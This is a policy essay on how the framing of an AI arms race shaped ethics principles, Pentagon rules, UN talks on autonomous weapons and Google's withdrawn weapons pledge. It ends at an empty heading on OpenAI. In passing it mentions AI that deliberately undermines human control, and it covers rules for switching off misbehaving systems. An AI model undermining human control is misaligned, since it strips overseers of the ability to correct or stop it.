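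Beijing takes AGI more seriously than it did a year ago, but there is still no public sign of a national programme to reach it before the United States. A secret programme is possible, though it would need many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes AGI in China as a bottom-up movement that is gradually gaining influence with the leadership. It also warns that Chinese companies understand the term differently and may not use it for work that Silicon Valley would recognise as a step towards AGI, so outsiders who search Chinese documents for the term could miss some of this work.

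## How did the framing shape the first AI ethics principles?

Between 2016 and 2021, companies, universities, governments and international organisations published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. Most were soft law, meaning norms that parties endorse but no court or regulator enforces. They came out in the same years as China's 2017 plan, Putin's remark and the National Security Commission's report, so the arms race framing may have shaped them.

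The arms race framing could have shaped the first AI ethics principles in several ways. Governments might have hurried to write rules before their rivals did. Drafters might have mentioned the race in their texts, either as a danger to avoid or as a contest that good ethics would help them win. They might also have left out anything that would restrict their own country, above all on military AI. In a few places, the wording of the documents is good evidence of this influence. Elsewhere the only evidence is timing, which is weak because fast technical progress and scandals such as Cambridge Analytica could also explain why so many people were writing principles at once.

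### Warnings against a race

The clearest case is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, developed these 23 principles around a conference of AI researchers in California. Principle 18 reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" (quoted in a California resolution on LegiScan). Under Principle 5, on "race avoidance", teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The Future of Life Institute (2017) explained at the time that Principle 18 is specifically about lethal autonomous weapons, while Principle 5 is about companies racing to create AI.

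The framing clearly influenced these principles, since the drafters referred to a race in their headings. They used the framing in its older sense, as a warning, like the 2015 open letter. OpenAI similarly included a concern about a race to AGI in its 2018 Charter.

The drafters covered less than the headings suggest, though. Principle 18 doesn't specify who should avoid an arms race, and it covers only autonomous weapons, not other military uses of AI such as software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. No principle deals with countries competing to lead in AI generally, although the last of the 23 holds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. An early critique, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, welcomed the weapons clause but described AI as an essential tool for military,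 economic and political competition, which extends far beyond autonomous weapons. In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute raised a practical problem with Principle 5, which was that companies might have to reveal trade secrets if they were really to cooperate.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released two years later, also contain a clause against racing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, published them on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several national research institutes endorsed the principles the same day. A paragraph on "Harmony and Cooperation" proposes a global system of AI governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race". BAAI didn't define "malicious", and the wording leaves room for other kinds of AI race, which suited China's plan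 to lead the world in AI.

In Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), Zeng said that the principles reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". This is evidence that a prominent Chinese institution wanted the world to see it opposing an AI race, even if the statement was public relations.

### Ethics as a selling point

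European officials instead presented ethics as a way to compete. The European Commission had appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published draft guidelines in December 2018 and a final version on 8 April 2019. The group received more than 500 comments between the two versions, according to Hughes-Jennett's *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its central idea was "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

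The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018) opened by describing AI as a great opportunity for prosperity and growth, "which Europe must strive to achieve". When the European Commission presented the final version, its vice-president Andrus Ansip argued that ethical AI could become a competitive advantage for Europe. The reasoning is that people use systems they trust, so companies that can show their systems deserve trust will win customers. This argument suited Europe, which had fewer leading AI companies than the United States or China but a lot of experience with regulation.

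The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, put the same idea into its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which its member governments adopted. The preamble includes the aim of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", and the OECD kept this clause when it revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024. The clause is stronger evidence than Ansip's remark because dozens of governments had to accept its wording, whereas a politician introducing a document can promote it however he likes.

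But the clause shows the influence of economic competition, which it would be a stretch to call an arms race. Several countries can sell trustworthy products at the same time, and one country's success doesn't threaten another's security. The clause may also have had a more modest purpose, such as persuading economics ministries and businesses that ethical principles wouldn't cost them much.

Still, defending ethics as good for competitiveness is risky. If customers prefer a cheaper or more capable product to one that follows the rules, the same reasoning supports dropping the rules. The OECD's principles appeal to human rights, democratic values and the rule of law as well as commerce. But a politician who had promoted ethics to voters mainly as a competitive advantage would have trouble defending it once it seemed to hurt competitiveness.

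Both sides also used their own political language in the principles. The HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Trump administration endorsed the OECD's text and that the text was intended for member states and other nations "that share democratic ideals". BAAI wrote that AI should support "a community of common destiny", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. This looks like an early version of the "values competition" that Schmidt and Work described in 2021.

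It didn't stop the rivals from agreeing, however. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's Recommendation. It probably helped that the principles were broad and that nobody had to obey them. (OECD recommendations are political commitments and have no legal force.)

### Did governments hurry to write the rules first?

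The 2019 dates look like a scramble. The EU's expert group published its guidelines on 8 April. On 17 May, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The OECD adopted its Recommendation on 22 May, and BAAI released its principles on 25 May. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) gives 28 May for BAAI's release, but Xinhua had already covered the release on 26 May. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dates the Chinese government's eight national principles to 17 June.

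But these texts took months to write, so they can't simply have been replies to each other. The OECD's expert group, with more than 50 members, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and an OECD committee approved the draft in March. The EU's group had a full draft by December 2018. BAAI could have chosen its release date with the OECD in mind, but nothing in its principles suggests this.

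Governments mostly kept any fear that a rival would set the rules out of their principles. The Asilomar, Beijing and OECD texts contain no argument of this kind. Drafters who explained why principles were needed soon pointed to the speed of the technology. For example, the preamble of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) refers to the challenge that AI's "rapid development" poses to its ethical implementation and governance.

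This does not prove that the fear played no part. Officials who wanted to get ahead of China or the United States would hardly have said so in a document they hoped other countries would endorse. Their motives would be easier to find in speeches, internal papers, and plans such as China's from 2017, which scheduled ethical norms alongside its targets for leadership. TechNode offers a simpler motive for the Beijing principles. Many Chinese researchers could read what foreigners were publishing on AI ethics, but few people outside China knew that Tencent and Baidu had made their own statements. BAAI may just have wanted Chinese researchers to take part in the international discussion.

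### How often do the principles mention military AI?

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) provides the best-known count of the issues that AI ethics guidelines cover. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, compared 22 major guidelines. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of them, accountability in 17, and the category "dual-use problem, military, AI arms race" in eight. Some sources instead cite 21 guidelines, 17 of them covering privacy, which are the figures from Hagendorff's 2019 preprint.

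He found the guidelines by searching six databases, following every link in the first 25 results and checking a public inventory of AI ethics documents. He left out anything more than five years old, anything not in English, most company policies, papers on only one or a few aspects of AI ethics, and documents with a purely national scope. He made exceptions to the last rule for the EU guidelines, an Obama administration report and the Beijing principles because they represented the three largest AI "superpowers", a term from the race thinking he criticized.

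Hagendorff's count is probably a little low. The preprint's table leaves the military row blank for the EU, Beijing and OECD texts. That is right for the OECD, which wrote nothing about military AI in 2019 and didn't add it in 2024, but it seems wrong for the EU. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) lists lethal autonomous weapons among the expert group's "critical concerns". Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that the group backed the European Parliament's call for a common EU position and a binding international ban. Hagendorff dates the EU document to 2018, so he may have used the draft, but Agence Europe reports that lethal weapons were already one of the most controversial subjects then.

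Whether to count the Beijing principles is more debatable. Hagendorff ignored isolated mentions of an issue unless a guideline was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions. The 766-word Beijing text arguably qualifies for this exception, and it mentions an AI race. He also writes that the guidelines do not discuss AGI, although BAAI called for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Adding the EU and Beijing texts would bring the total to ten of 22, still far fewer than the number that address privacy.

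However, his category is broad because it combines three different subjects. "Dual use" can also refer to technology with both harmless and harmful uses, so a guideline about criminals misusing AI could count without mentioning the military. And since he excluded documents on specific topics, his numbers can't show that people neglected military AI entirely. Campaigners and diplomats were already working on autonomous weapons elsewhere, and the Pentagon adopted its own AI principles in February 2020.

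Hagendorff offers an explanation for the gap that does not depend on the arms race framing. The issues that appear most often are ones that engineers can treat as technical problems. Google, Microsoft and Facebook, for example, had all released software for detecting or reducing unfair bias, but no software tool can end an arms race. *Taming the Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, also attributes companies' reluctance to set strict standards for military research to confusion over whether the same norms should govern civilian and military work. Google was more specific than most, and ruled out building weapons in its 2018 principles. The OECD is an economic organisation, so it would not be expected to write rules for armies.

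All of these factors would have kept military AI out of many guidelines even if nobody had spoken of an arms race. Isolating the framing's effect would require a case where drafters included military AI or international rivalry and someone then removed it.

### What governments changed in UNESCO's drafts

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is one such case, because several drafts of its Recommendation survive. A group of experts wrote the early drafts, and governments then negotiated the final text.

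UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (May 2020) stated that economic competition was taking place within and between states and between multinational companies, and that it could cause AI strategies and regulations "to be focused on national and commercial interests". UNESCO's experts then held a public consultation, which produced more than 50,000 comments.

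In September, the experts finished UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It kept the point about rivalry in a milder form, calling on countries to cooperate so that national and commercial interests and economic competition would not be the only things guiding AI strategies. The experts also added a list of the ethical issues that AI raises, ending with "weaponization".

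Governments then revised both passages. The *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which an intergovernmental meeting approved in June 2021, dropped the reference to economic competition and left only a hope that ethical principles would guide national AI strategies. It also removed "weaponization" from the list and added "security and policing" and "dual use". The governments limited the Recommendation to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate" and specified that states would apply it "on a voluntary basis". All of these changes stayed in the version that UNESCO adopted that November.

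Not every change weakened the text. The June version adds the aim of stimulating "the peaceful use of AI systems". In September 2020 the experts had written that humans should make the final determination in scenarios involving life and death. The adopted Recommendation keeps this and adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The addition is broad enough to cover autonomous weapons, although "as a rule" allows exceptions and the passage doesn't mention weapons. The experts had also softened some language themselves between May and September 2020, when they replaced a statement that AI should avoid "conflict and violence" with a more general commitment to promoting peace.

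The drafts are good evidence of what changed and roughly when, but not of why. Governments with military ambitions may have wanted to keep the word "weaponization" out of a global standard. But they may also have thought that weapons belonged in the separate UN talks on conventional weapons, and the new limit to UNESCO's mandate fits that explanation at least as well. The United States can't have voted for the changes, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that rivalry between states narrowed this ethics initiative. Negotiation records showing which governments asked for which deletions could settle the question.

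Governments agreed that AI "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance, but they apply the agreement voluntarily. UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial* (2021) overstates this by describing the agreement as explicitly banning these uses.

### Does the race undercut what the guidelines ask?

Hagendorff thinks the race does more damage after the principles are written than during the drafting. He argues that people in China, the United States and Europe constantly compare themselves with each other, and that the fear of falling behind becomes a main motive for developing AI. Ethical considerations then start to look like impediments, and people may drop them from research altogether. Developers take fewer technical precautions, and research groups and companies talk and cooperate less. He expects this whether the race is "a mere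 narrative or a harsh reality", since people who believe they are in a race will act accordingly.

Hagendorff also argues that people in a race divide the world into their own group and an opposing one. Research on such groups finds that people devalue outsiders and stop seeing them as individuals. This conflicts with ethical warnings against dividing people this way. He concludes that developers could turn the race into global cooperation only by giving up this way of thinking.

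The argument is reasonable, but he doesn't support it with a case of somebody dropping a principle because of the race. Some of his other evidence suggests that guidelines fail for more ordinary reasons. He cites a controlled study by McNamara and colleagues from 2018, which asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make eleven ethical decisions, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Participants who saw their profession's code of ethics first did not answer significantly differently on any of the decisions from those who hadn't seen it. None of them were under competitive pressure, and if a code of ethics has so little effect in those conditions, the race can't be the main reason that it has little effect on people who do face such pressure.

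Hagendorff also blames commerce. Companies want to make money from AI quickly, engineers get little training in ethics or power to raise concerns, and guidelines come with no means of enforcement. These problems would exist even if firms competed only within one country. The race with China may make them worse by adding a patriotic motive to the commercial one that executives and officials already had. Testing this would require seeing whether a company or government kept a specific promise while its rivals were catching up. Most of the principles from these years, such as a commitment to "inclusive growth", are so general that it is hard to tell whether anyone has violated them.

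### Which principles still guide policy in 2026?

The OECD's principles have lasted best. Its Recommendation is still in force, and governments are due to review it again by 2029. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws and guidance. The competitive clause in the preamble is therefore still part of a standard in use, although the definition has probably had much more practical effect.

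UNESCO's Recommendation also remains in place as a voluntary standard. The EU expert group's guidelines now matter mainly as a source for the EU's AI Act, which cites them and, unlike them, is legally binding.

The other two, which explicitly warned against a race, have less influence on policy today. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page describes the principles as widely recognised as formative for later efforts, but that is the institute's assessment of its own work. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists a California resolution supporting them as enacted in November 2024, though the resolution creates no obligations for developers. In China, the government published its own principles within a month of BAAI's, and binding regulations have since become more important than either. The warnings may have little to do with this difference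 in influence, because a private institute and a research academy wrote these two texts, while governments adopted the OECD and UNESCO texts.

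## How has the framing shaped rules for military AI?

Most early AI ethics principles did not address weapons, but the open letter of July 2015 dealt only with them. The Future of Life Institute released it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets.

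The signatories warned of an arms race that they believed had not yet started. They thought one would be almost inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with these weapons. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they expected every significant army to mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords to soon buy them on the black market. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories also pointed to earlier bans that had worked, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

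Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, considered the same prospect but focused on how to compete. He publicly asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make lethal decisions and the machines proved faster. In November 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told a National Security Commission conference that whichever nation harnessed AI first would have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years, and said, "We have to get there first."

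Both sides assumed that one country's progress would push others to follow. They disagreed about whether a ban could hold and how dangerous it would be to come second. The signatories' claim that the weapons would be cheap poses a problem for both positions. A ban is hard to enforce if anyone can make the weapon, especially when the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update that no inspector can see. But if every army can soon make the weapon, the first to build it won't keep its advantage for long.

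### The Pentagon's five principles

Five days before Esper's speech, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, proposed ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. Esper adopted a revised version on 24 February 2020. The principles apply to all military AI, from payroll software to weapons.

- Responsible: personnel must use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain responsible for how the military develops, deploys and uses AI. An officer can't blame the software for a bad strike.
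- Equitable: the Pentagon must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, such as a recognition system that makes more mistakes with some groups of people than others.
- Traceable: the relevant staff must understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and its data sources, design and documentation must be open to audit.
- Reliable: each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon must test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
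- Governable: engineers must build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

None of these rules out any kind of weapon, and "appropriate" leaves the military to decide how much human judgement is needed. The board had wanted the military to be able to shut down systems that showed unintended "escalatory" behaviour, but Esper's version dropped "escalatory" and refers only to unintended behaviour. That still includes escalation, which is the danger when two armies' automated defences react to each other, but no longer mentions it specifically.

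Officials presented the principles as setting the United States apart. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, contrasted its attention to ethics with Russia's and China's military use of AI, which he said raised concerns about human rights and international norms. Esper had complained in his November speech that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous and capable of lethal strikes. When he adopted the principles, he also said the United States and its allies had to adopt AI faster.

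Here the framing probably helped an ethics initiative, since it gave officials who cared mainly about competition a reason to support one. It can't be the only reason the Pentagon has AI principles, though, because any army would want weapons that its staff understand, that work as intended and that it can switch off. A comparison with China also sets a low standard, because the United States could drop many of its safeguards and still look better.

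### Hegseth's order

Six years later, Pete Hegseth used the same rivalry to argue for fewer safeguards. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued his order on 9 January in a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth describes military AI as a race five times, once as "the AI arms race". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells commanders that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

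Hegseth does not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means that a system reliably does what its developers or users intend, so he may be telling the military to tolerate AI that sometimes does something else. But elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" for policies that agree with each other, and the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology, so he could have meant that offices shouldn't wait until everyone agrees. The first meaning seems more likely in a document about AI models. In both cases, he treats delay as the greater risk without giving evidence of how large either risk is.

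In the unclassified text, Hegseth refers to "adversaries" without naming China or Russia. He says the United States already leads them, and he attributes the race to the pace of innovation in America's own private sector. His most specific deadline requires the military to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline depends on American software companies rather than a rival army, which is odd for an arms race.

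Some of Hegseth's other instructions bear directly on the 2020 principles. The department's AI office must report every month on how fast its main projects deploy AI, but he asks for no matching count of accidents or errors. He also wants to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. He made the same point in a speech that month, saying "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He might mean obstacles that slow testing rather than the tests themselves. Even so, 30 days is very little time to test a new model for each of its military uses, as the "reliable" principle requires.

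Under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", Hegseth also redefines responsible AI to mean models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Which earlier rules remain in force?

Hegseth's memorandum mentions neither the five principles nor Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 version also requires the AI in these weapons to be consistent with the five principles.

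Hegseth repealed neither the directive nor the principles, but he made both easier to set aside. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The directive and the principles are internal policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

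A second document, the national security memorandum NSPM-11, went further. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

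| Rule | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of war and acts of Congress | Among much else, the 2026 defence act requires cybersecurity frameworks for AI and teams to assess it | Binding; Hegseth's board cannot waive them |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over force, and senior review of many autonomous weapons | Trump ordered an update; its outcome is unclear |
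| The five principles of 2020 | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable AI | Hegseth did not withdraw them, but his order takes priority where they conflict |
| Biden's national security memorandum | Several layers of review before deployment | Trump rescinded it in June |

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes the defence act's requirements. It is a US Navy officer's guide for managers who have to follow both the act and Hegseth's order.

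Much of the ethical language has survived. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that AI systems in the field are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These requirements are close to those of the "governable" and "responsible" principles. But on Small Wars Journal's reading, Trump removed the layered review before deployment, which had given officials a chance to check whether a system met those standards.

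The directive's future is harder to predict. According to Small Wars Journal, the update may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping people involved in lethal decisions. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) suggests the update could signal a major change. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

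### What does the public accept?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey conducted in the month of Hegseth's order. It covered 9,000 people, with 1,000 each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were picking possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

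People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the autonomous defence system lowest. Even so, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) The researchers note that the question described a defensive system. An autonomous weapon for attack, the kind that the 2015 signatories wanted to ban, would probably have been rated lower.

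Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more overall support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted overall support, although it did predict lower support for the autonomous system. Campaigners against "killer robots" may therefore find it hard to turn the public against the target-recommending AI that armies already use.

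In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of military AI, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people may follow the logic of a security dilemma, reasoning that if AI is dangerous and other countries are building it, their own country needs it too. Another explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful rate both its risks and its uses highly. They can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

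The survey also found that distrust of Russia was associated with support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Trust in China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. If fear of China were driving public support for military AI, these results would probably show some sign of it. But the survey had no question about whether people believed in an AI race, and it did not cover Russia, Israel or Ukraine.

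### Voluntary rules between states

The Biden administration tried to spread rules much like the Pentagon's five principles. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, minimise unintended bias, test systems for well-defined uses, and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon or use.

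More than fifty countries have endorsed it, mostly American allies and partners. China and Russia have not. The February version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped this in November. (The United States and China later made a separate statement on the subject.)

The Netherlands and South Korea started another process, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summits has shrunk over time.

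- The Hague, February 2023: about sixty countries, including both the United States and China, backed a short "call to action". The hosts did not invite Russia, and Israel took part without signing.
- Seoul, September 2024: about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.
- A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

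Neither power seems to have given a detailed public reason for staying out in 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would gain if they both accepted it. He said governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. He added that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The Netherlands signed, so the dilemma does not make refusal inevitable, at least where the rules are voluntary.

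### The UN talks

Only the UN talks in Geneva had a realistic chance of producing binding rules that included the major military powers. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that governments used to ban blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014 and passed to a group of government experts in 2017. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any state can block them. In 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 152 to 4 for a resolution calling for urgent action. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a similar resolution.

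The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted treaty negotiations to start by 2026, so much depended on the CCW's review conference that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The UK, Germany and France proposed negotiating a text without first deciding whether it would be binding.

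The opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. Before the conference, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they argued existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, was enough. The United States preferred guidelines and proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia also raised procedural objections and cited its 2024 paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The International Committee of the Red Cross says existing law does not deal adequately with the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

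*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account rests on corridor talk. Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, supporters of a treaty retreated from a protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still committed states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

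Governments ultimately agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it is binding only after they have drafted it, and each will still have a veto. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2015 letter, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had settled for just talking while the weapons "enable atrocities". Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could write stronger rules there, but probably without the countries most likely to build the weapons.

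### Did states refuse because of their rivals?

In November the United States, Russia and Israel defended existing law, and none of them mentioned a competitor in their reported arguments. Russia came closest when it appealed to defence interests. The Associated Press report published by ABC News does link the outcome to military powers "jockeying for dominance" and says that Russia and the United States want more freedom to act, but this is the reporter's explanation.

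Diplomats have good reason to avoid mentioning rivals, since a government that says it needs autonomous weapons to beat China gives the treaty's supporters an argument. People writing for a domestic audience have been more open. When the National Security Commission rejected a global ban in 2021, it doubted that anyone could verify one and thought Russia and China would probably not keep their commitments. This argument is about rivals, but fear of cheating is a reasonable ground for refusing a treaty even without an arms race.

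The legal argument is also at least partly sincere. The United States has resisted binding rules under presidents of both parties, and it told the Geneva talks as early as 2018 that autonomous functions could make weapons more accurate and spare civilians. Still, a state that is satisfied with existing law should find it fairly easy to accept writing that law down. By Løvold's account, Friday's draft would mainly have "specified" and "codified" the law, with new rules only "where appropriate", and Russia was still refusing to negotiate anything hours later. Russia may have feared the new rules that the "where appropriate" clause could lead to. But a wish to avoid new commitments explains its conduct better than a disagreement about what existing law requires. Russia also has a reason unrelated to talk of an AI race, because it already uses autonomous drones in its war against Ukraine.

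The United States backed away even from voluntary rules after Biden left office, and the change of administration explains this better than rivalry with China does. The rivalry was intense under him too, yet his administration wrote the Political Declaration, endorsed the first two REAIM documents and voted for the 2023 resolution, so rivalry alone can't explain the retreat. The new officials drew a different conclusion from the rivalry. Shanahan had treated ethics as an American advantage over China, while Hegseth treats many of the same safeguards as a source of delay.

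In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It has since defined the unacceptable kind narrowly, as weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban without giving up much. The commission's belief that Chinese promises would be empty is hard to test because China has not offered to make a more demanding one.

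A government that held back from binding rules only because of its rivals could offer to accept them if its rivals did too, though it would see little point if it expected them to cheat. The United States did not make that offer in November. It instead proposed guidelines that every country, including its rivals, would be free to ignore.

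## What has the framing done to companies' ethical commitments?

Governments mostly avoided binding themselves on military AI, but some AI companies promised that they would not build certain things, or that they would stop under certain conditions. Several have since changed these promises. Comparing the old and new wording, and the reasons the companies gave, helps show whether they were worried about China, worried about each other, or wanted the Pentagon as a customer.

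### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google faced an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that these promises appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had ruled out technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

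Google deleted that passage on 4 February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the new principles, replaced it with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google now promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. An engineer asked to work on missile-aiming software could previously have pointed to a rule against it. International law permits most weapons, and the new wording lets the company decide whether to take on such work.

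Google cited competition as one reason for its new principles. It wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that "democracies should lead in AI development", working with companies that share their values to develop AI that "supports national security". It didn't name China. It also said that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, and that governments and industry bodies had published common standards. But Google never mentioned that it was dropping the weapons pledge, an omission that Senator Markey's office complained about in its *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions* (2025), so readers have to infer the link between the race and the deletion.

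The race can't fully explain the deletion, because Google made the pledge a year after China's national AI plan and Putin's remark, when newspapers were already writing about an AI arms race. Domestic politics had changed more by 2025. Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the deletion, and the Pentagon was buying far more AI than it had in 2018.

In the same post, Google also strengthened some of its other commitments. It announced tighter security recommendations to stop people from stealing its models, and a new section of its safety framework on AI that deliberately undermines human control. A company that believes it is in a race has reasons to do both. If a model is stolen, for example, the company could lose its lead, and the public would be in danger.

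### OpenAI's military ban and its Charter

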